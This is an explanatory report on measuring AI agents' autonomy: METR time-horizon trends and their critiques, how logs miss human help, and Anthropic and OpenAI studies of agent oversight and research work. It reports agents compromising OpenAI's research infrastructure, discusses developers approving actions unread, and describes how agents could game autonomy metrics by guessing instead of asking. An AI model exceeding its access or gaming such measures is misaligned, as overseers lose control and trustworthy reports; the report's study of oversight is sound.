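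Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. A project that splits easily would then count as shorter than one that takes as much work but is harder to split.

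### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgement

In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection.

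The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that The Information named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and said the task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found. A working week is roughly three times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the models improved.

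The new open-ended tasks test whether this progress extends to work that no program can score. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics partly because of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best when software can check each one immediately. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR included such work because it matters for automating AI research.

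The models did worse on these tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that none of the designs was useful to METR's staff. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

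Models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article says no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the two accounts seem to differ on whether a borderline result counts as a pass.

Ratings like these are hard to turn into a trend. A time horizon requires a clear success or failure on many tasks of different lengths, but here an expert has to read and judge each answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would need much more research.

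### Does the curve create the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. It adds that METR mainly tests new models that are likely to beat the old ones, and that developers are trying to improve their models at this kind of task.

If a collection has about the same number of tasks at each doubling of length, each additional success multiplies the horizon by roughly the same factor, so a steady rise in the number of tasks solved will look like exponential growth in hours. METR left some models out of its January release because they were far from the best when they came out.

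The curve doesn't determine how many more tasks each new generation of models will solve. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, point out that a model's horizon is calculated without using its release date. If models stopped improving, the chart would go flat. In its defence, METR says that an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

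Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection, that some doublings of the horizon are harder to achieve than others. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

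This mostly affects older models, since the horizons of the newest ones are well above 30 minutes. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take days or weeks, which is a reason for caution about the new, longer tasks. METR had tried more flexible curves in its research notes, but they did no better than the logistic one. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate flexible curve to each model. When Nguyen and Fithian instead gave all the models one shared shape, their predictions of which tasks a model would solve improved.

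### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR's calculation treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran it with the uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. If half of the people who try a task give up, the times of the other half make the task look easier than it is.

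METR found that these errors also have an effect in the opposite direction. Random errors in the human times weaken the measured link between task length and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For the most capable models, this curve reaches 50% at too long a task length, so their horizons are overstated. In one estimate from METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for this would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

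The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate too. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

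The estimates could also be wrong because about 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. When METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, which would take it from 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which it says seem legitimate. Either way, the estimate for a leading model can depend heavily on a small part of the collection.

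### Are the tasks too tidy?

Critics most often object to the tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which reanalyses METR's data, observes that software could score all of them automatically, and that reinforcement learning does best on such tasks. It also notes that human time can be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Models still fail some simple spatial reasoning problems that take a person seconds, but quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. This is less of a problem within METR's collection, since Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI difficulty well overall.

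Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each of their tasks had. The critical essay *the length of horizons* highlights the results. The longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier HCAST tasks than the length of those tasks would predict.

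METR accepts most of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests score it. METR also gave agents real issues from open-source projects and checked whether they failed just because they lacked background the developers had. METR's *Research Update* (2025) says that staff read every issue and believed that none required private knowledge. That makes missing information a less likely explanation, at least for those projects, where the developers communicate in public. In many companies, an agent would also lack what people had said in meetings.

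METR also argues that the growth trend applies more widely than the specific horizon lengths, because it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons. Many people who share the chart ignore that distinction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says their posts imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, require knowledge built up over time and have goals that no program can score.

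Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between METR's tasks and real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives for METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons for METR's tasks are extrapolated from an index that combines many other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, gaps of this size would fit METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will "range over several orders of magnitude".

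## What counts as human help, and how often do people give it?

No one helps the agent during METR's tests, so METR doesn't have to decide what counts as help. In ordinary use, a developer works with the agent, so a finished task reflects both the agent's ability and the developer's choices. Researchers who want to separate the two mostly use session logs, which contain the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls. These logs show some kinds of help clearly but miss others entirely.

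### Six kinds of help and the traces they leave

People start helping before the agent starts working. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began supervising their agents during configuration and planning, and kept checking afterwards. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) notes that earlier research distinguished between control set up in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. Sorting help by the trace it leaves is more useful for counting it.

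| Kind of help | What a session log usually keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions beforehand | The text of the request | How much of the problem the developer had already solved |
| Approvals | Whether a person or a setting said yes | Whether the person read what they approved |
| Answers to the agent's questions | The question and the reply | Questions the agent should have asked but didn't |
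| Corrections | The developer's message | Changes the developer made directly in the code |
| Interruptions | When the developer stopped the agent | The reason, unless the developer typed one |
| Repair afterwards | Usually nothing | Who fixed what, and how long it took |

A questionnaire can catch help given in the request itself. The one in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has separate options for an agent that asked for input a few times, needed a minor suggestion, made major errors and needed redirection, or stopped early and needed prodding. Another option covers an agent that completed the task but "required significant scope clarification upfront", which a count of interventions would miss.

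Repairs are the hardest kind of human help to detect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to the agent's actions, and found 16,118. The search could not detect developers who rejected the agent's work or fixed the code without saying so. In over 90% of the episodes it found, the conversation didn't show whether anyone had solved the problem. In the rest, developers said they had taken over 5.5% of the time, which Tang and colleagues consider a likely underestimate.

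In 91% of the episodes with a visible solution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. This share is high partly because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected, so the data would mostly leave out errors that the agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

Linking conversation logs to the finished code reveals some of the repairs that the logs alone miss. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that links the two line by line. The developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote before committing the rest to the project's permanent history.

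Even these data leave out sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, because the tool uploads a log only when there is something to commit. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues estimated that this average would drop to 66 if abandoned sessions made up another 10% and each scored zero.

### Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code

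The best-known figures on how people supervise coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. The company analysed millions of interactions from two sources. From Claude Code, it studied whole sessions, from the first request to the last reply. From its public API, which other firms use to run their own agents on Claude, it sampled nearly a million individual tool calls across a wider range of uses. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the conversations, and its researchers did not read them.

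The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more and given it more ambitious work, and the product itself improved.

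The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, measured autonomy fell because the users and their tasks changed, even though the agent was no less capable.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. According to Anthropic, beginners check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

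Experienced users may also interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily were probably unlike the typical beginner from the start. The interruption rate is also measured per turn. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as much work as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per unit of work than a beginner's 5%.

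Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get a password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask some unnecessary questions.

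On the public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex work less closely even though more can go wrong.

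Anthropic's post reports that interventions in its staff's own sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It explains how Claude judged the difficulty and success of those sessions, but not which human acts counted as interventions. The drop doesn't contradict the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because a session with fewer, longer turns can have fewer interventions in total even if people interrupt a larger share of the turns. Anthropic compares the long turns and falling interventions with METR's much longer task horizons and concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

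Anthropic lists several limits. The data cover one company's models and one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Claude's classifications may be wrong. The study also covers only late 2025 and early 2026, before Auto mode became the default, so the same measurement today would be a weaker indicator of how much people trust the agent.

### Who makes the decisions in a session?

Interruptions and approvals show when a person acted, but not how much of the thinking they did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, from execution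 decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the invoice example, the developer made a planning decision by ruling that old invoices should stay as they are, and the agent made an execution decision by choosing where to change the code. A typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions by Claude in each. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

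Users who knew more about the task also got more work from each prompt, typically twelve actions for an expert and five for a novice. This supports the suspicion that skilled users' turns contain more work, although the study rated expertise in the task, not experience with Claude Code. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

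Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success requires firm evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Experts give much of their help in the request itself, which most intervention counts ignore. An agent will therefore look more autonomous when knowledgeable people use it.

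The study can't show whether experts intervene more or less than novices, because its classifier identified experts partly by whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is present to answer. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, so the figures probably understate how much Claude Code does without supervision.

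### Do independent data agree?

Baumann and colleagues took some of the same measurements on their own collection of Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so in both sources most turns are short and a few are very long. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

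The sources disagree about how often the agent asks questions. In the SWE-chat data, Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues give Claude Code's tool for presenting questions as their example of a clarification request. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary messages. The users also differ, since SWE-chat covers only open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of those sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

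Interruptions are a small part of the help that people give. Users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts. On about 46%, they let it finish and then objected, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Interruptions and objections together affected about half of all prompts, so counting only interruptions would miss roughly nine out of ten of these interventions.

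### Differences between developers

The amount of help an agent gets depends heavily on who is using it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking them to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share of developers who gave a 4 or 5 ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing.

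To compare the effect of the person with the effect of the activity, Wu and colleagues treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

They then estimated that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Knowing who gave a rating therefore helps to predict it much more than knowing which activity it was for.

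Neither accounts for the remaining 70.3%. Part of it may come from developers trusting agents with different tasks, such as one who trusts them with tests but not databases and a colleague who does the opposite, and part may be measurement error. The developers' share may also be somewhat too high, because some people pick high numbers on any scale. The sample isn't representative. The team recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, then discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

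A smaller survey found similarly varied preferences. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, asked 21 experienced users of coding agents how often they wanted the agent to check in. Eleven preferred key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues then built an agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to ask. They gave it the same two programming tasks twice, once with an invented history for a cautious developer and once with one for a permissive developer. Over 11 file changes, it checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. On the same tasks, Claude Code, given written rules describing the two developers, checked in twice for the cautious developer and never for the permissive one.

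This can mislead a company comparing two agents. If its more cautious engineers try one product and the more relaxed ones try the other, the second will probably seem more autonomous even if the products are identical. Assigning engineers at random, or having each engineer use both, would remove most of this difference.

### Why people step in when they don't need to

An intervention doesn't show that the agent would have failed without it. In Anthropic's February study, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and found Claude slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Another 19% could have happened without any mistake by the agent, because the user had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step (7%) or changed the requirements (5%).

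People also step in because they expect trouble. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent describes what it intends to do before it changes anything. Baumann and colleagues found that the call that moves the agent from planning to action makes up only 0.1% of tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Many of these users stopped the agent before it had changed any code. Some had surely spotted a bad plan, but others may have stopped a plan that would have worked because they preferred a different one.

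The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). These are often good reasons, but an overcomplicated solution can still work. When it does, a developer who simplifies it improves the code, but the agent could have completed the task without that help.

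### Why people fail to step in when they should

The opposite error makes an agent look better than it is. It occurs when a log records an approval as human oversight even though the developer didn't look closely. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful with actions, and 61% of them also often approved at least one type this way. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

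People may also be too busy or too tired to catch problems. Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents write.

Even an attentive person may notice an error too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16, about four steps too late for a developer to rescue the run.

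In the SWE-chat data, code from sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines introduced 0.47 detectable security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Users committed the flawed code, so at least some of these flaws were committed without a user intervening. Users pushed back about equally often whether they or the agent wrote the code, so the pushback rate did not reflect the difference in security flaws.

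### A useful question can lower the score

When an agent asks a question, the task usually no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if asking was the right thing to do. Suppose two agents each work on ten billing bugs, and each bug involves a choice that only the developer can make, like whether new rounding rules should apply to old invoices. The first agent asks every time and fixes all ten. If answers count as interventions, its unassisted success rate is 0%. The second agent never asks and guesses right six times, so its rate is 60%.

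The second agent can score even higher if nobody notices the wrong guesses. Its session log will then show ten reported successes and no interventions, a rate of 100%. Four customers may discover the mistakes before the developer does. By then other code may rely on the wrong rule, and fixing it will take longer than answering a question would have. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing what to ask, makes the same point about unnoticed misunderstandings and reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions.

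Counting questions as help gives a company that wants to publish a high autonomy rate an incentive to train its agent to guess instead of asking, which would raise the rate immediately. It is better to count questions separately from corrections and check whether each question was necessary. An agent should not lose credit for asking for a password it cannot otherwise get, but it probably should for asking something the request already answered.

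### How many tasks could the agent have done alone?

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks. The agent completes 40 without help, completes 35 after help, and fails 25. The unassisted success rate is 40%. We want to know how many tasks the agent would have completed if nobody had been allowed to help.

The first 40 tasks certainly count, because the agent did them alone. If help never hurts, the 25 failures don't count, since an agent that failed with whatever help it got would also have failed without it. The uncertainty is all in the 35 tasks that succeeded after help. If a is the number of these that the agent would have finished anyway:

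share it could have done alone = (40 + a) ÷ 100, where a is between 0 and 35

The share of tasks the model would have completed without help therefore lies between 40% and 75%. It equals the unassisted success rate, 40%, if every task that succeeded with help would have failed without it. If none of the help was necessary, it equals the plain success rate of 75%, which includes helped tasks. More tasks of the same kind would not narrow the range, because a helped task doesn't show what would have happened without help.

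The size of Anthropic's "deployment overhang" depends on the true figure within this range. If the figure is 70%, people helped with 30 tasks that the agent could have finished alone, and the company could safely give the agent more freedom on those tasks. If the figure is 42%, nearly all the help was necessary.

Knowing why the developer helped can narrow the range a little. If five of the 35 helped tasks needed a password that only the developer had, the agent could not have completed them alone, and the upper limit falls to 70%. Help is harder to classify when the developer changed the requirements, because the agent might have completed the original task alone but not the one the developer ended up wanting.

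The assumption that help never hurts can also be wrong. A developer might insist that the invoice error comes from currency conversion and lead the agent away from the real fault. Suppose people had helped with 15 of the 25 failed tasks. If bad advice caused all 15 failures, the agent could have done as many as 90 tasks alone, though the lower limit would still be 40%.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

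A tester has to see what happens without the help to find *a*. Zhao and colleagues, who trained a small model to decide when an agent needs stopping, point out that a log records only what happened in the session, so they had to use judgement to label past interventions as useful or not.

A tester could estimate what the agent would have done without a developer's help by copying the session. When the developer sends a correction, the harness would save the project and the conversation, then continue one copy with the correction and another without it. If the agent had asked a question, the second copy would get a standard reply saying that nobody is available and that it should use its best judgement. A grader who doesn't know which copy received help would then score both results.

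If the agent finishes 14 of the 35 helped tasks in the copies without help, the estimate becomes 40 + 14, or 54%. With one run per task, chance could move that figure by about six percentage points either way, so the range shrinks from 40–75% to roughly 48–60%. Running each copy several times would narrow the range further. The tester could also copy the sessions that failed after help, to check whether the help did harm.

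*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a diagnosis of an agent's error is correct. It restores the agent's situation just before the suspected mistake and replaces the faulty action with a better one. As a placebo, it also restores the same situation, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue, because a fresh attempt may succeed by luck.

A failed attempt can succeed by luck when it is rerun without help. *MASIF* (2026) reran failed attempts by groups of cooperating AI agents, and in one set of mathematics problems 42.1% succeeded without any correction. Correcting the error did not clearly improve on that rate, although it did help in four other settings. Without the uncorrected reruns, the corrections would have appeared to cause all of those successes.

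*ReplayRCA* uses a simulated environment in which repeating the same actions always gives the same results. Real software work is harder to reproduce because a company's agent may have sent an email or changed a live database, and neither is easy to undo or safe to repeat. The tester would also need an isolated copy of those systems.

If a session contains several corrections and the tester removes only the first, the agent may take a different path, and the developer's later messages will no longer fit. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, address this problem with a simulated user, an AI model that infers from the recorded session what the developer wanted and writes new replies. Its replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, the highest among the simulators they compared. But in about half of the replays, it added interventions of its own by asking for work the real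 developer had never requested.

A simpler experiment, which doesn't require copying sessions, is to decide at random before each task starts whether anyone may help. This would measure directly how many tasks the agent completes alone. But developers who know they can't step in later may choose easier tasks or write longer instructions, and the count would miss this help. The tester should therefore settle the tasks and the wording of the requests before the random draw.

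## What do OpenAI and Anthropic report about agents in their own research?

OpenAI and Anthropic can follow an agent's work further than most outside researchers can because they have their own staff's session logs, code and internal messages. In autumn 2026, both companies used these records to describe what agents do in AI research. OpenAI measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers delegate, while Anthropic estimated how much of its total research and development Claude leads.

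### OpenAI's September account

OpenAI published the first of two accounts on 6 September 2026. It used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions from January to July by whether the agent in each session did what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long each would take a person, rather than by the timed human attempts that METR pays for. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

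The agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's chart of success rates excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

In these figures, "researcher" means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A success rate for "researcher tasks" therefore covers a good deal of ordinary engineering.

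OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. A system could meet that definition even if people corrected it on most of its long tasks, so the claim is consistent with the high intervention rate. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

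According to the September account, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, their total running time had been less than the humans' working time. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase in experiments.

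One piece of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with failing experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these requests. Agents probably now do much of this troubleshooting. But a researcher may ask an agent why an experiment crashed and still fix it by hand, so the drop in requests is better evidence that agents are useful than that they finish work alone.

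### A list of the jobs in AI research

AI research ranges from choosing what to study to keeping thousands of chips running. OpenAI categorised the work its researchers delegate to agents using a taxonomy from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American jobs. The job in O\*NET closest to an AI researcher has tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computers, so Epoch AI wanted a list detailed enough to show which parts of the job AI has taken over.

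Its list has over sixty tasks in six categories:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering plans
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and hardware
- analysing the results
- communicating findings and decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for instance, contains monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to the public. Epoch AI split a task further if its parts might be automated at very different times. It took extra care over tasks that need "taste", such as judging whether a training method is worth trying at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

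OpenAI used the taxonomy to classify the text its agents produced, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

The amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of importance, though. A decision to abandon a research direction can take one sentence, while an agent may write thousands of lines when debugging. The small share of tokens for planning is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but a token count could not show whether agents had begun to influence those decisions.

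Epoch AI describes the taxonomy as a first attempt, based on how people work now. Future AI systems might make progress in quite different ways. They might also make some human tasks unnecessary, such as writing a memo to summarise the main findings, if they can share what they have learned in other ways.

### From 23% to 46%

OpenAI published its second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. This time it estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. EconoTimes reports that the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

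We can roughly convert these figures into a time horizon by treating each group as a single task length in the middle of its range, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and drawing a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two success rates. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which would mean a doubling every five months. This estimate is fragile because two points always fit such a curve perfectly, so we can't tell whether it has the right shape, and because the March horizon is well below the shortest task in either group.

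The rates also differ a lot by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Monitoring may well be easier for an agent, since a training run produces a steady stream of measurements to check. Part of the gap could also come from what counts as success. Many training runs are healthy when someone asks for a check. If 60 out of 100 checks were of healthy runs, an agent that always replied "no problems" would be right 60 times. An agent asked to write new serving code couldn't succeed by giving the same reply every time, because the code has to work.

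In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the lower figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. But that 75% includes any tasks that agents finished with help, which the September account suggests are common. If agents finished 30% of all tasks with help, for example, the failure rate would be 45%.

### What changed between March and October

OpenAI used an updated method for its comparison of March and October, so the November figures and the September chart don't form a single trend line. The accounts also define success differently. In September, OpenAI charted successes whether or not anyone had helped, and reported interventions separately. In November, it counted a task as a success only if nobody had intervened.

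OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due only to more capable agents. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes some of this problem, because a shift from long tasks to short ones can't by itself raise the rate within a group. But the rate could still change if researchers assigned different three-hour tasks than before.

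That effect could raise or lower the rate. Researchers who have used agents for months learn which jobs suit the agents, and delegating more of those jobs would raise the rate. They may also delegate more ambitious work, which would tend to lower it. OpenAI's September account says that delegation of higher-level work was becoming more common. If this lowered the rate, the agents improved by more than the figures suggest.

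Researchers' own work also changed for other reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system and restored it with heavy restrictions. Teams had to rebuild their workflows. EconoTimes adds that new hires and transfers increased the work on safety and alignment, which by September was 77% above its January level. When a research organisation moves people to different projects, it will also give its agents different tasks.

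The agents' budgets also grew. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's use of agents was worth more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day in October, more than double the September figure. OpenAI says that more activity, more expensive models and changes to the harness can all raise this value. A buyer who spends far less per task probably won't get the same success rate, even with the same model.

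Agents' running time also rose. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. The total can exceed 24 hours because most researchers run several agents at once. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents.

When researchers run several agents in parallel, the measured success rate depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a researcher starts four agents on the same bug, keeps the one good fix and discards the rest. A classifier that counts each session as a task would record a 25% success rate, while one that counts the bug as the task would record 100%. This choice will matter more as running several agents at once becomes normal.

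### What OpenAI's researchers say

OpenAI also interviewed some of its researchers, who criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless output. They said that humans had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from its work on the GPT-6 Astra model, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

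The success rates can't show this change because they count completed tasks, including routine checks that may contribute nothing to the next model, and can miss valuable ideas that an agent suggests in conversation. Interviews are better for finding out where ideas came from, but these cover only a few staff members, who have a stake in their employer's product. The staff may also find it hard to say who had an idea first when they developed it in conversation with an agent.

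OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. EconoTimes reports an alternative trade of 30% of the team's computing power. Both trades were hypothetical, so the answers indicate how highly researchers value agents but don't measure how much work the agents do. Researchers might value a tool that highly even if it needed constant supervision, as long as it saved them time overall.

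Outsiders can check little of this. Epoch AI's taxonomy is public, so other companies can classify their own work with it, and anyone can test OpenAI's released models on similar tasks. But outsiders can't read the sessions to check how the classifier labeled successes and interventions or estimated how long a person would have taken. Without the original requests, they also can't tell whether researchers chose easier tasks in October than in March.

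### How Anthropic measures AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly.

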